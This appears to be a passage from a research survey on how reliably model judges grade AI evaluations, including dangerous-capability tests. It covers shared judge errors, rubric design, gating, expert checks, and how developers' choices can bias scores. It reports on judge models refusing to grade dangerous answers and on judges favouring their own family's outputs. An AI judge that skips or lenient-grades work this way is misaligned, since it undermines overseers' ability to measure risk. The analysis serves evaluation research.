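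Unanimous panels can still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs. All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label matched the human majority on 290 of them (91%). Over the full set, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have been right about 94% of the time. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a "wrong" label is sometimes a reasonable reading. Even then, nine models that choose the same minority reading provide less evidence than nine independent judges would.

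Neither of these studies used detailed rubrics, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) did in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three standard language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five judges applied the same criteria to 5,003 human-labelled items from nine sets of ordinary material, such as chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies, learners' essays and dialogues.

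Seven of the nine sets use ordered levels for most criteria. On all seven, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The gap was wide on the learners' essays, where the average weighted kappa for Jev and the three language models was 0.38 with each other and 0.18 with the human labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of the seven sets, 84 in all. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts, or 96%. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been about 50%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 87% and 48%. Replacing the three language models with more expensive ones from the same companies barely changed the result for Jev.

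Some of this overlap may not be error. Among items that several people had rated, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on ones the raters disagreed on. Rao and Callison-Burch also tentatively suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the rubric text. Such unwritten conventions would mislead judges from every developer in the same way, as would a rubric slanted by the company that wrote it.

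Peng and colleagues found less overlap in judges' errors on research reports and coding transcripts, after removing ambiguous criteria. Clear criteria may therefore reduce shared errors, but nobody has tested this directly. For now, evaluators shouldn't assume that a panel of models from several developers is much better than its best member. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the panel's median verdict never beat the most accurate single judge by a statistically clear margin. Adding a judge helps only if it is right where the others are wrong, and evaluators need human labels to check that.

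### Clearer rubrics that brought judges no closer to people

If judges disagree because a rubric is vague, rewriting the vague parts should help. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a way of doing this without any human grades:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric into separate clauses.
2. Five judges apply every clause to a practice set and give short reasons for their verdicts.
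3. A program works out how often the ten possible pairs of judges disagree on each clause. For each quality that the rubric covers, it selects the most disputed clauses, up to five and never more than half of them.
4. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, after reading the disputed answers and the judges' reasons. If the judges had unanimously passed some answers and unanimously failed others, the new clause comes with up to two such pairs as examples.

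As a control, the editor followed the same instructions to rewrite an equal number of clauses that the program had not selected. The judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They graded news summaries, replies in casual dialogues, and medical chatbot replies from HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the criteria. All three sets already had human grades, which Han and Kim used only to evaluate the results.

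The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for agreement between judges. To show how well the five judges' combined score agrees with people, it uses Kendall's tau for the summaries, macro-F1 for the medical replies, and Spearman's correlation, which also compares rankings, for the dialogues.

| Task | Clauses rewritten | Between judges | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | None | 0.577 | 0.501 |
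| News summaries | Disputed | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| News summaries | Others | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| Medical replies | None | 0.375 | 0.681 |
| Medical replies | Disputed | 0.362 | 0.659 |
| Medical replies | Others | 0.359 | 0.665 |
| Dialogue replies | None | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| Dialogue replies | Disputed | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| Dialogue replies | Others | 0.678 | 0.748 |

On the summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement between judges by 0.069, with a 95% range of 0.046 to 0.092. Rewriting other clauses did not raise agreement, so the method had found the clauses that the judges read differently. But agreement with the experts did not measurably change (−0.007, with a range of −0.037 to 0.021).

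The other two tasks showed no clear benefit. On the dialogues, agreement between judges rose by less than the minimum of 0.05 that Han and Kim set in advance. On the medical replies, agreement between judges did not rise, and agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, though not significantly after correction for the number of tests. On all three tasks, the judges agreed slightly more with people when the editor rewrote the less disputed clauses, but these differences could be due to chance.

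The likely reason is that the editor could not know which reading of a clause the human graders had used. In the DNA-ordering case, some judges might think that a saved draft counts as a confirmation. The editor could resolve the disagreement by writing that any reference number on the page is enough. Every judge would then wrongly give the transcript a 5. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous clauses, then using a few human grades or the human graders' original instructions to decide what those clauses mean.

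The study's editor and three of its five judges are Claude models, which may interpret a Claude-written clause in the same way. The rewriting also changed only five of HealthBench's 34 criteria, covering 15% of the verdicts, so it had little chance to affect the HealthBench result. The ranges are wide enough to include a small gain or loss in agreement with people. Despite these limitations, an evaluator who measured only agreement between judges would have counted the new rubric for summaries as a clear success.

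A preliminary check in the same study shows how wording can produce a shared error. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked it as met for a reply that consisted only of a follow-up question. Haiku correctly explained that the reply should fail, but gave the opposite verdict. The negative wording had apparently obscured the fact that a reply that fails the test does not meet the criterion.

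### What "as good as a human" means when experts differ

Human grades can't settle every question either, because experts disagree. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 finance and law questions with rubrics written by professionals. For 101 of these questions, two experts and three model judges each decided whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met every criterion. The table shows how well each grader agreed with an expert.

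| Grader | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

Two of the model judges score slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1. Akyürek and colleagues treat these differences as too small to matter, which seems right. "As good as a human" here means that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agree with an expert about as well as a second expert does.

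That claim is weaker than it sounds, because a judge could agree with an expert more closely than two experts agree with each other. Suppose that half of the criteria are met, graders err equally often in both directions, and their errors are independent. The kappa between two graders who are right with probabilities p and q is then (2p − 1)(2q − 1). A kappa of 0.589 between two equally good experts implies that each is right about 88% of the time. A perfect judge would reach a kappa of 0.77 with either of them, and a judge with a kappa of 0.60 would be right about 89% of the time. If the judge shares some of the experts' misconceptions, its accuracy is lower than this estimate. Some disagreements between experts are also reasonable differences over what a criterion requires, rather than errors, so there may be no single right verdict for the judge to match.

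Another common test compares the judge with the majority of several experts. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models write operational plans, accepts a judge only if its kappa with the majority is at least as high as the average kappa between individual experts. On 190 verdicts, the chosen judge reached 0.54, while the four human planners averaged 0.43 with each other. A judge can pass this test while being less accurate than every expert, because a majority is usually more accurate than its members. For example, three independent experts who are each right 90% of the time agree in pairs 82% of the time. A judge that was right only 84% of the time would agree with their majority just as often, so it would pass. *MA-Bench* partly guards against this with a separate requirement for how well the judge detects failures.

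A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, even without reading the answers. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets contains answers to everyday questions, some written by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. A single human rater matched the other raters' average level 55% of the time, while the judges matched the human label 65% to 72% of the time. But a simple rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the label 68% of the time. The judges' higher agreement therefore doesn't prove that they assessed the content well.

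A model judge usually grades every answer, so misreading one criterion can shift every score in the same direction. When ten experts share the grading, one expert's odd habit affects only a tenth of the answers.

### One fatal error in ten steps

A judge can grade every criterion correctly and still give a misleading score. Suppose a model writes a ten-step protocol for making yoghurt, and the rubric gives one point for each correct step. Nine steps are right, but the other is to add the live culture while the milk is still close to boiling. The protocol scores 90%, even though it won't produce yoghurt because the heat kills the bacteria.

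A protocol that gets everything right except the instruction to label the jars also scores 90%, and it produces good yoghurt. The total doesn't reflect whether the protocol works, but no measure of reliability would reveal this, because judges could agree perfectly on all twenty steps. Likewise, in the ordering case, an agent that does everything except place the order still reaches the pass mark of 5.

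In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem in medical advice. They had a model insert one clinical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning, into an otherwise unchanged answer, then graded both versions against the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. On all three, the two versions most often got the same score. On HealthBench, which did best, the chance that the original answer scored higher was 0.599, counting ties as half, where 0.5 would mean that the scores did not distinguish the two versions.

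Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of 117 pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the reviewers took most seriously and the rubrics detected least. Ties were also the most common result with each of two other judges on the HealthBench answers, so a second or third judge would often have confirmed the misleading score. Nobody had checked the original answers, so they may have contained errors of their own, but that doesn't explain why adding another error left so many scores unchanged.

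The rubric in the yoghurt example at least deducts a point, but these rubrics often had no criterion that covered the error. Farrow and colleagues tried adding criteria for the kinds of error they had planted. The added criteria caught 91% of the fabricated evidence and 62% of the treatment errors, but they also flagged genuine studies as invented. Adding criteria works only for errors that the rubric's author foresees.

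Comparing answers with a good example may catch more mistakes than scoring them with a rubric. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), comparison with such an example caught 50.9% of planted mistakes, while rubric scores caught 10.5%.

Giving the crucial steps more weight helps only up to a point. PRBench's criteria carry weights from −10 to 10, and the lowest are for errors that make an answer "fundamentally invalid". But an answer that earns all the points on an 80-point rubric and loses 10 for such an error still scores 88%. Rubric writers can also get the weights wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 human-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In ten of the rubrics, criteria the panel rated less necessary tended to carry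 more weight.

### Mandatory criteria and their cost

A more direct remedy is to make some criteria mandatory, so that failing one overrides the total. Evaluators often call these criteria gates. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) uses them for 223 professional tasks, such as assessing a takeover offer, and gives zero to any answer that fails one. The best of 16 models passed the gates on 27.9% of the tasks. When models scored zero on a task, they still met about half of the other criteria, so an additive score would have rewarded polished work on the wrong problem. *GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark, likewise gives zero to any answer with a critical safety error.

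Examiners use the same idea with people. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a training programme for health workers in Nigeria in which trainees had to perform every critical step correctly but only 80% of the others.

Gates discard information. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, uses them only for the main conclusion of some tasks, because elsewhere a gate "would equate one miss with twenty". *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, uses a milder gate that caps the score, for example at 60%, when a solution fails an essential criterion. The cap keeps a flawed solution from scoring well but still lets it score above a worthless one.

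Gates also make scores less reliable because, as with an all-or-nothing rule, a single mistaken verdict can decide the result. If a judge gets 5% of its verdicts wrong, independently, a flawless yoghurt protocol with three mandatory steps scores zero 14% of the time.

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, found a similar weakness in a medical course at Heidelberg University. Students had to pass each of two written exams and a practical exam. Each exam's scores had a reliability above 0.75, but the estimated kappa between the overall pass/fail decisions from two equivalent sets of exams was only 0.47. The requirement to pass every part was one cause. Another was that only seven of 147 students had failed any part, and kappa tends to be low when one result is rare. Dangerous-capability tests on hard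 tasks have the same problem, except that passes are the rare result.

Additive rubrics therefore tend to overstate a system's capability, by giving credit to answers that wouldn't work, while gated rubrics tend to understate it, when a judge wrongly marks a gate as failed. Evaluators can limit the second risk by reserving gates for steps whose failure would ruin the result, and by having an expert check those few verdicts. In the ordering case, only the confirmation clearly needs a gate. Ordering two tubes instead of one is a mistake, but the DNA still arrives. Evaluators should also report the additive score alongside the gated one.

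## How reliable is model grading of dangerous-capability tests in practice?

Most of the evidence on model judges so far comes from essays, chatbot replies and ordinary coding. Only a few studies have compared model judges with people on dangerous-capability tests or closely related tasks, and their results vary widely. On reports about hacked computers, three judges agreed very closely with a security expert. On instructions for a laboratory project, experts checked only answers that the judge had passed, and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them.

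### RAND's first grader for laboratory protocols

RAND published its first autograder for biology in June 2025. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the autograder to score 11 models on knowledge questions and on protocols for common laboratory techniques. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest.

Biologists with doctorates wrote a separate list of items for each question. Dev and colleagues, who reused the material in 2026, say these lists focus on conceptual accuracy, experimental design and clear explanation. The three biologists who graded the set's 48 answers had no training module beforehand.

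Persaud and colleagues report that the autograder matched human experts when it applied their rubrics. They call this finding preliminary and say that firm conclusions about the autograder's accuracy need a more rigorous study. Their summary gives no figure for agreement between the two. The nearest figure comes from RAND's 2026 study, in which a different judge, GPT-4.1, had an average error of 12% of the scale on the 48 answers.

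Those 48 answers all came from Mistral-7B, a small model. If the claim of parity rests on them, we can't infer much from it about how well the autograder scored GPT-4 or Claude Opus 3, whose answers were probably longer and had subtler mistakes.

Persaud and colleagues also want to improve the rubrics by covering more techniques and addressing problems with clarity and the order of steps. A rubric that only lists items can easily miss steps done in the wrong order. For example, if a yoghurt rubric gives one point each for heating the milk, cooling it and adding the culture, a protocol that adds the culture before the milk cools still gets all three points.

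*LabCompiler* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary laboratory work, checked its model judges by having eight biologists with three to five years of research experience rescore 30% of the responses. Two biologists independently scored each of these responses with the judges' rubric, without knowing which model had written it or what score the judges had given it. This design can show how much experts differ from each other as well as from the judges.

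*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Terra to grade free-text answers to 149 tasks, one criterion at a time, and reports no significant difference in scoring between two judge models. The two judges could still have disagreed about individual answers, even with similar average scores.

### The UK institute's long-form tasks

*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a test that the UK institute developed before February 2025 to find out whether a model could guide a person through a whole laboratory project. Each task asks for step-by-step instructions. A good answer is more than 3,000 tokens long, about ten times the length of an answer to an ordinary test question, and would take an expert several hours to write.

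In the published example, the model must explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. Experts wrote a rubric with scores from 0 to 10, in which each level includes the requirements of all lower levels. The judge starts at the lowest level, stops at the first requirement the answer doesn't meet, and returns the last level completed. A score of 5 or more means the instructions are "feasible". The judge grades each answer ten times, and the institute takes the median. The institute can also use a panel of judges from different model families.

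This ladder prevents an answer from making up for a missing essential step with good work elsewhere, but it also means that a single wrong verdict can change the score by several points. Pencharz and colleagues describe two answers that both score 2 because they lack the same component. With that component, one would score 3 and the other 8, so a judge that wrongly credits the second answer with it raises the score by six points. The institute also calculates a partial-credit score, which gives one to four points for each requirement regardless of its place on the ladder, so evaluators can tell the two answers apart.

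For each task, the institute picks five random answers that the judge called feasible and has two experts grade them. On the petunia task, the experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of the answers they checked. Many of these answers proposed a generic vector (the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant), but the rubric requires a particular one to be named. The experts applied that rule strictly, as instructed, while the judge was often lenient.

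This could change the headline result substantially. The judge rated 86% of the answers from o1-preview, the best model tested, as feasible. If experts had rejected 70% of those, the figure would have been 26%. This is only an illustration, because the experts saw a small subset of answers from several models, and an answer can lose points and still score at least 5. Repeating the grading ten times would not have helped if the judge was lenient in most of its runs.

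The experts' scores may not have been more useful than the lenient judge's. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector makes success more likely. If a reader could easily choose a suitable one, the judge misapplied the rubric but better assessed whether the instructions would work. They suggest either dropping the requirement or stating in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong. They also say that such problems are hard to foresee and tend to appear when new models write more detailed answers.

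In the institute's check, experts see only answers that the judge passed, so they can find answers it scored too high but not good answers it failed. Pencharz and colleagues warn that the judge will give a low score to a valid method that the rubric doesn't list. Failing a good answer is the more worrying mistake in a dangerous-capability test, and an evaluator can find it only by also giving experts some of the failed answers.

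The judge's scores reportedly correlated strongly with expert grades, but only after several rounds of changes to the rubric and prompt. The source gives no figure for the correlation. Little of that work carried over to new tasks. Even after the changes, the judge occasionally credited an answer with information it didn't contain, and it could not check whether the answer's facts were true.

### Reports on hacked computers

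The closest agreement between a model judge and an expert comes from a test of cyber defence rather than attack. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a copy of the disk from a computer that the researchers had broken into, and alerts from a security product. The agents had to work out what had happened and write reports and a repair plan. For ten such computers, security experts wrote a total of 280 checkpoints, each with a pass criterion and a source of evidence. Judges scored detection from 0 to 3 and planning from 0 to 2.

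The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, and the final score was the average of their scores. Any two judges gave the same score on 72% to 75% of checkpoints, and their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 to 0.87. GPT-5.4 Pro was the strictest, while the other two scored slightly above the average.

A security expert then graded ten agents' work on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. Quadratic weighted kappa between the expert and the judges was 0.94, and the average gap was 0.15 points. The scores were within one point of each other on 98% of checkpoints, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because one point is a third of the detection scale and half of the planning scale.

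The judges' scores seem to have been closer to the expert's than to each other's. Pairs of judges disagreed on 25% to 28% of checkpoints, and because they gave whole-number scores, each disagreement was at least one point, so their average gap was at least 0.25 points. The expert's gap was smaller, probably because Wang and colleagues compared the expert with the average of the three judges, which cancels out some of their individual errors.

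With only one expert, we can't tell how much a second would have differed. The roughly 600 gradings also cover only 60 checkpoints, so they provide less information than 600 unrelated ones. Still, the results are good evidence that these judges could apply this rubric. The rubric made their task easier because the researchers had carried out the attacks and knew what each agent should find. Reading finished reports instead of long transcripts also made it easier.

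Wang and colleagues note that the judges were slightly stricter than the expert and so less likely to overstate the results. Strict grading is cautious when a test measures defensive skill, but on a test of attacking skill it would make a system look less dangerous than it is.

They also argue that averaging removes the effect of differences in strictness, because each judge is about equally strict with every model. That holds for the ranking of models, but the average score still depends on which judges are on the panel. If an evaluator replaced a lenient judge with a strict one, every model's score would fall, and a model just above a danger threshold could drop below it.

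The researchers found little self-preference, but their method makes it look smaller than it is. They compared each judge's score with the average of all three judges, including that judge. If a judge scores models from its own family 0.3 points higher than the other two judges do, its score is only 0.2 points above the average.

### Evidence for the EU's Code of Practice

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built a public tool that tests models for the four kinds of systemic risk singled out in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, they tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Their safety scores describe a model's propensity for harm, such as whether it complies with a harmful request, more than its capabilities. It is usually easier to judge whether a model complied than whether its instructions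 would work.

If a benchmark has a reference answer or a fixed rule, the pipeline grades with it. Otherwise, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each apply the benchmark's rubric. Two people also graded a small random sample of responses without seeing the judges' scores. The table gives Cohen's kappa, with the number of responses in brackets.

| Risk | Between people | Luna with people | Sonnet with people | Luna with Sonnet |
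|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | 0.84 (15) | 0.84 (15) | 1.00 (5) | 0.86 (1,884) |
| Cyber offence | 0.78 (25) | 0.89 (25) | 0.84 (25) | 0.76 (3,000) |
| Loss of control | 1.00 (5) | 1.00 (5) | 1.00 (4) | 0.78 (550) |
| Harmful manipulation | 0.79 (50) | 0.66 (50) | 0.71 (49) | 0.84 (6,605) |
| All | 0.82 (95) | 0.78 (95) | 0.79 (83) | 0.83 (12,039) |

Overall, each judge agreed with the human graders nearly as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. But more than half of the human-graded sample concerns manipulation, where the judges agreed with each other more than with the humans. The evidence comes from only 40 responses for weapons and cyberattacks, and from at most five for loss of control. A judge that matched the human graders 80% of the time would match them on all five about a third of the time.

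The test items are another source of error. Public benchmarks may have ended up in the models' training data, so Emmerson and colleagues base the final score on reworded requests and invented scenarios instead of the original wording. The judges apply the original criterion to the new version. A blinded human rater compared 96 new versions with their originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. If a rewritten request is no longer harmful, the result will be misleading even when the judge correctly records that the model complied.

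### When a judge or a model refuses

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to grade 12 responses, so its comparison with human grades covers 12 fewer responses than GPT-5.6 Luna's. Ten of the 12 are among the 15 responses about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which means Sonnet's perfect kappa in that category is based on only five responses. The comparison between the two judges also leaves out the 12 responses, because it includes only those that both judges graded.

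Emmerson and colleagues don't explain the refusals, but a judge trained to avoid dangerous material is most likely to refuse when an answer contains a lot of it. In a dangerous-capability test, those answers are often the successful ones. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are successes, and the judge refuses to grade ten successes and two failures. The measured success rate is 11% among the 88 graded answers, or 10% if the evaluator counts the refused answers as failures. Both are about half the true rate of 20%.

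When the first judge refuses to grade some answers, a second model can supply the missing grades, but having it grade only those answers can introduce another bias. If the second judge is stricter, that mainly affects the grades of the most dangerous answers. It would be safer to have the second judge grade every answer and to have an expert read the ones the first judge refused to grade.

Refusals by the tested model create a similar problem. In SecRespond, Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten computers, the one the researchers had infected with a self-spreading software package. Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine, and it came first of 23 models on detection with 79.0%. Counting the refused task as zero would have lowered its score to 71.1% and its rank to eighth.

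Leaving out the refused task is more reasonable when measuring capability, because a refusal doesn't show that the model couldn't have done the work. The other models' averages should then cover the same nine tasks. On those nine, Opus 4.7 still comes first, ahead of Opus 4.6 with 77.9%, so the omission didn't create its lead, though it could have if the gap had been narrower or the missing task much harder.

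### Scores in developers' system cards

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, but none of these studies compared experts with a judge that a developer had used for its own release decision. A kappa of 0.94 on computer-defence reports doesn't show how reliable those judges are, because the same model may grade more strictly or more leniently with a developer's own rubric.

Readers of a model-graded score in a system card need to know who checked that particular judge, on how many answers, and with what result. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers should at least state whether they validated the judge against experts, against another autograder, or not at all. Agreement with another autograder is much weaker evidence than agreement with experts, because two model judges can share the same errors.

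Results from outside testers need the same detail. SecureBio's report on recent OpenAI models uses both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Only the open-ended ones require a grader to interpret a rubric, so a single average over both formats would hide how much of the result depends on the grader.

### Why these tests are harder to grade than essays

A judge can grade an essay from its text alone, but an agent's final report may omit or misstate what the agent did. In SecRespond, the judges didn't need the transcript because the checkpoints listed what had actually happened to the computer. When the final report may be false, as in the DNA-ordering case, the judge has to read the transcript, which can be tens of thousands of tokens long.

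Few people can check the judge's work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can write code for laboratory robots and design DNA fragments. They note that such computer-based work used to require experienced biologists. Grading it requires similar experience. The human comparisons for the tests in this section used one to three people per answer, which is enough to catch a very poor judge but leaves the experts' own error rate uncertain.

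RAND withholds the rubrics for both of its biology tests, so outsiders can't rerun its judges or look for ambiguous criteria. Wang and colleagues published their benchmark, as did Emmerson and colleagues, so other researchers can repeat the grading. But publishing even harmless material carries a risk, because the rubric can end up in a model's training data.

When successes are rare, even a good judge's passes can be mostly wrong. Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful answers and 5% of failures. If half of 100 answers are successes, it passes 45 of them and two or three failures, so about 95% of its passes are correct. If only two answers are successes, it passes about five failures, and only about 27% of its passes are correct. Experts can find the wrong passes by reading every pass. Estimating how many successes the judge misses is harder, because at that success rate a random sample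 of 50 answers would contain about one success. Successes were not rare in SecRespond, where agents' average detection scores were between 52% and 79%.

The judge may also have less knowledge than the system it grades. Emmerson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5. This may not matter much when the judge checks whether a model complied with a request, but it matters more when the answer is a long technical plan, because a weaker judge may miss a subtle error and has to rely on the rubric. A detailed rubric makes up for the missing knowledge only if the system uses a method that its writers foresaw, which becomes less likely as systems become more capable.

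## Can developers who write the rubric and read the grades bias the result?

A judge can apply a rubric faithfully and still give a slanted score, because the slant can be in the rubric itself. When a developer tests its own model, its staff may write the criteria, choose the judge, read the grades and decide what the score means. The argument that this can bias the result has four premises:

1. A rubric leaves room for choice, because several different rubrics for the same task would be reasonable.
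2. Those choices can move a score across the line that decides what the developer does next.
3. The developer has a stake in the result and sees scores while it is still choosing.
4. Agreement between judges doesn't reveal the slant, because all the judges apply the same rubric.

If all four are true, a developer can publish a score that judges agree on almost perfectly, even though an equally reasonable rubric would have led to the opposite decision.

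Developers can bias the result without cheating. A researcher who rechecks the grading only when a score surprises her will gradually move the results towards what she expected. The bias can go in either direction. A high score on a dangerous-capability test can lead to expensive safeguards or a delayed release, so a company has reason to hope for a low one. But a high score also makes a model look impressive, and a safety team may want one to support its case for caution.

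### Where a developer's choices enter

In the DNA-ordering case, each of these choices could push the score down or up.

| Choice | Could lower the score | Could raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Require the agent to enter the sequence itself | Accept a part bought ready-made |
| Worked examples | Show a near-perfect order that fails | Show a flawed order that passes |
| Judge | Pick a strict model | Pick a lenient model |
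| Revised instructions | Tighten the wording after a surprising pass | Loosen it after a surprising fail |
| Re-grading | Recheck only the passes | Recheck only the fails |
| Pass line | Require 6 points | Require 4 points |
| Borderline transcripts | Treat a saved draft as no order | Treat it as an order in all but name |

Rechecking only the passes or only the fails is enough to bias the results. Suppose 50 of 100 transcripts deserve to pass, and the judge wrongly passes five and wrongly fails another five, so its total is still 50. If staff recheck only the passes, they remove the five wrong ones and report 45. When the UK institute checked its petunia task, experts likewise saw only answers that the judge had passed, though nothing suggests that the institute wanted low scores.

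Revising the instructions after seeing scores is harder to object to, because evaluators such as the UK institute also find bad criteria this way. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes the practice in a sample of exemplary reporting, in which two experts write a rubric, a research team refines it while reviewing the autograder's output, and two more experts check it. The second pair may well catch mistakes, but they can't tell whether the team stopped refining when it liked the scores.

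### Five rubrics and one decision line

Suppose an agent attempts the ordering task 100 times, and the developer will treat the model as capable if at least 50 attempts pass. Five people each propose a rule for what counts as a pass.

| Rule for a pass | Why it is reasonable | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| All six criteria | One slip can spoil a real order | 41 |
| At least five, including the right product and quantity and a confirmed order | The laboratory needs exactly what it asked for | 46 |
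| At least five, including a confirmed order | Without a confirmation, no DNA arrives | 49 |
| At least five, including a confirmed order, and a ready-made part is acceptable | The agent obtains the DNA either way | 52 |
| Any five, and a ready-made part is acceptable | A person could easily click the last button | 57 |

Under each of the five rules, two judges agree on at least 98 of the 100 transcripts, so their totals differ by at most two. Totals under different rules differ by as much as 16. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would find all five rules equally good.

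A developer that picks one rule at random before the test has a 40% chance of reporting a score of 50 or more. Suppose instead that the developer looks at the score and, if it is 50 or more, suspects that the rule is too lenient, picks one of the other four at random and reports the new result, whatever it is. The chance of reporting 50 or more falls to 10% (2/5 × 1/4). If the developer rechecks scores below 50 instead, the chance rises to 70%. In both cases, the developer changes the rule at most once, for a reason that would sound like quality control.

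Trying all five rules and reporting the lowest score has a larger effect. The five scores average 49, and the lowest is eight points below that. If the gap were the same for another model, its scores would have to average 58 before the lowest reached 50.

These invented scores are close to the line. If they had run from 10 to 26, the choice among the five rules wouldn't have mattered. Developers also rarely base a decision on one test, and independent errors on several tests tend to cancel out. But rechecking only unwelcome results would bias every test in the same direction, so adding tests wouldn't remove the bias.

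### How far real choices move scores

In their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish criteria based on the task, on outside knowledge such as professional standards, and on existing model outputs. Criteria based on existing outputs can catch errors that nobody foresaw, but whoever writes them already knows something about how models will score.

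The choice of criteria also partly determines the grades. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rubric wording, found that rubric text alone, without the answers, predicted judges' verdicts better than chance. The wording may not have caused the verdicts, since some requirements are harder to meet than others. But a developer could still shift a score by including more hard requirements or more easy ones.

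Developers have less room to bias a test when a program can check the outcome. In the ordering case, a program can check whether the supplier's page returned a confirmation, so that step requires no judgment. Someone still has to decide whether the confirmation is mandatory and how many successes count as a capability.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured the effect of several of these choices. Ten reasoning models judged 600 answers to very hard exam questions and were given the correct answer each time. The researchers varied how detailed the prompt was and how much the judge reasoned, producing 60 versions of the judge. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and rarely depended on the version.

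The prompt and the choice of judge model did affect which kind of error the judge made. The study defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching the model changed it by up to 56.1 points. If 3.5% of verdicts are wrong, detailed prompts lower the tested system's score by about 2 points, and switching the model moves it by up to about 4. A 4-point drop would take a score of 52 below a threshold of 50.

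That estimate may be too low for dangerous-capability tests, where judges often have to interpret a rubric instead of checking an answer against a key. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also counted a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 versions agreed on it, so an error that nearly all of them made would count as correct.

In a second task, the judges rated the sentiment or toxicity of short sentences. Their average ratings typically differed from people's by only 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but changing the rating scale alone could shift the judges' averages by up to 0.93 points. Most design choices are therefore harmless when a researcher makes them before seeing the scores, but someone who sees the scores first can end up with one of the few harmful ones.

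The rubric for the petunia task, a real dangerous-capability evaluation, includes a disputed rule about naming a particular vector. The decision whether to keep that rule will affect many scores, and whoever makes it could defend either choice on reasonable scientific grounds.

### Judges that favour their own model

A developer may also choose its own model as the judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether models favour their own answers when grading one criterion at a time. Twelve models answered the same tasks, then graded their own and one another's answers.

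The researchers measured how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had actually failed it. To separate favouritism from general leniency, they divided this rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge overlooks its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models.

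The first set of tasks has instructions such as "no commas", and the second has code that must pass hidden tests. A program can check the answers in both. The third is HealthBench, the set of medical chatbot replies. An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95% range lies entirely above 1.

| Judge | Instructions | Code | Medical replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15* | 1.54* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97* | 1.00 |
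| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78* | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71* | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34* | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30* | 0.83 | 1.12* |

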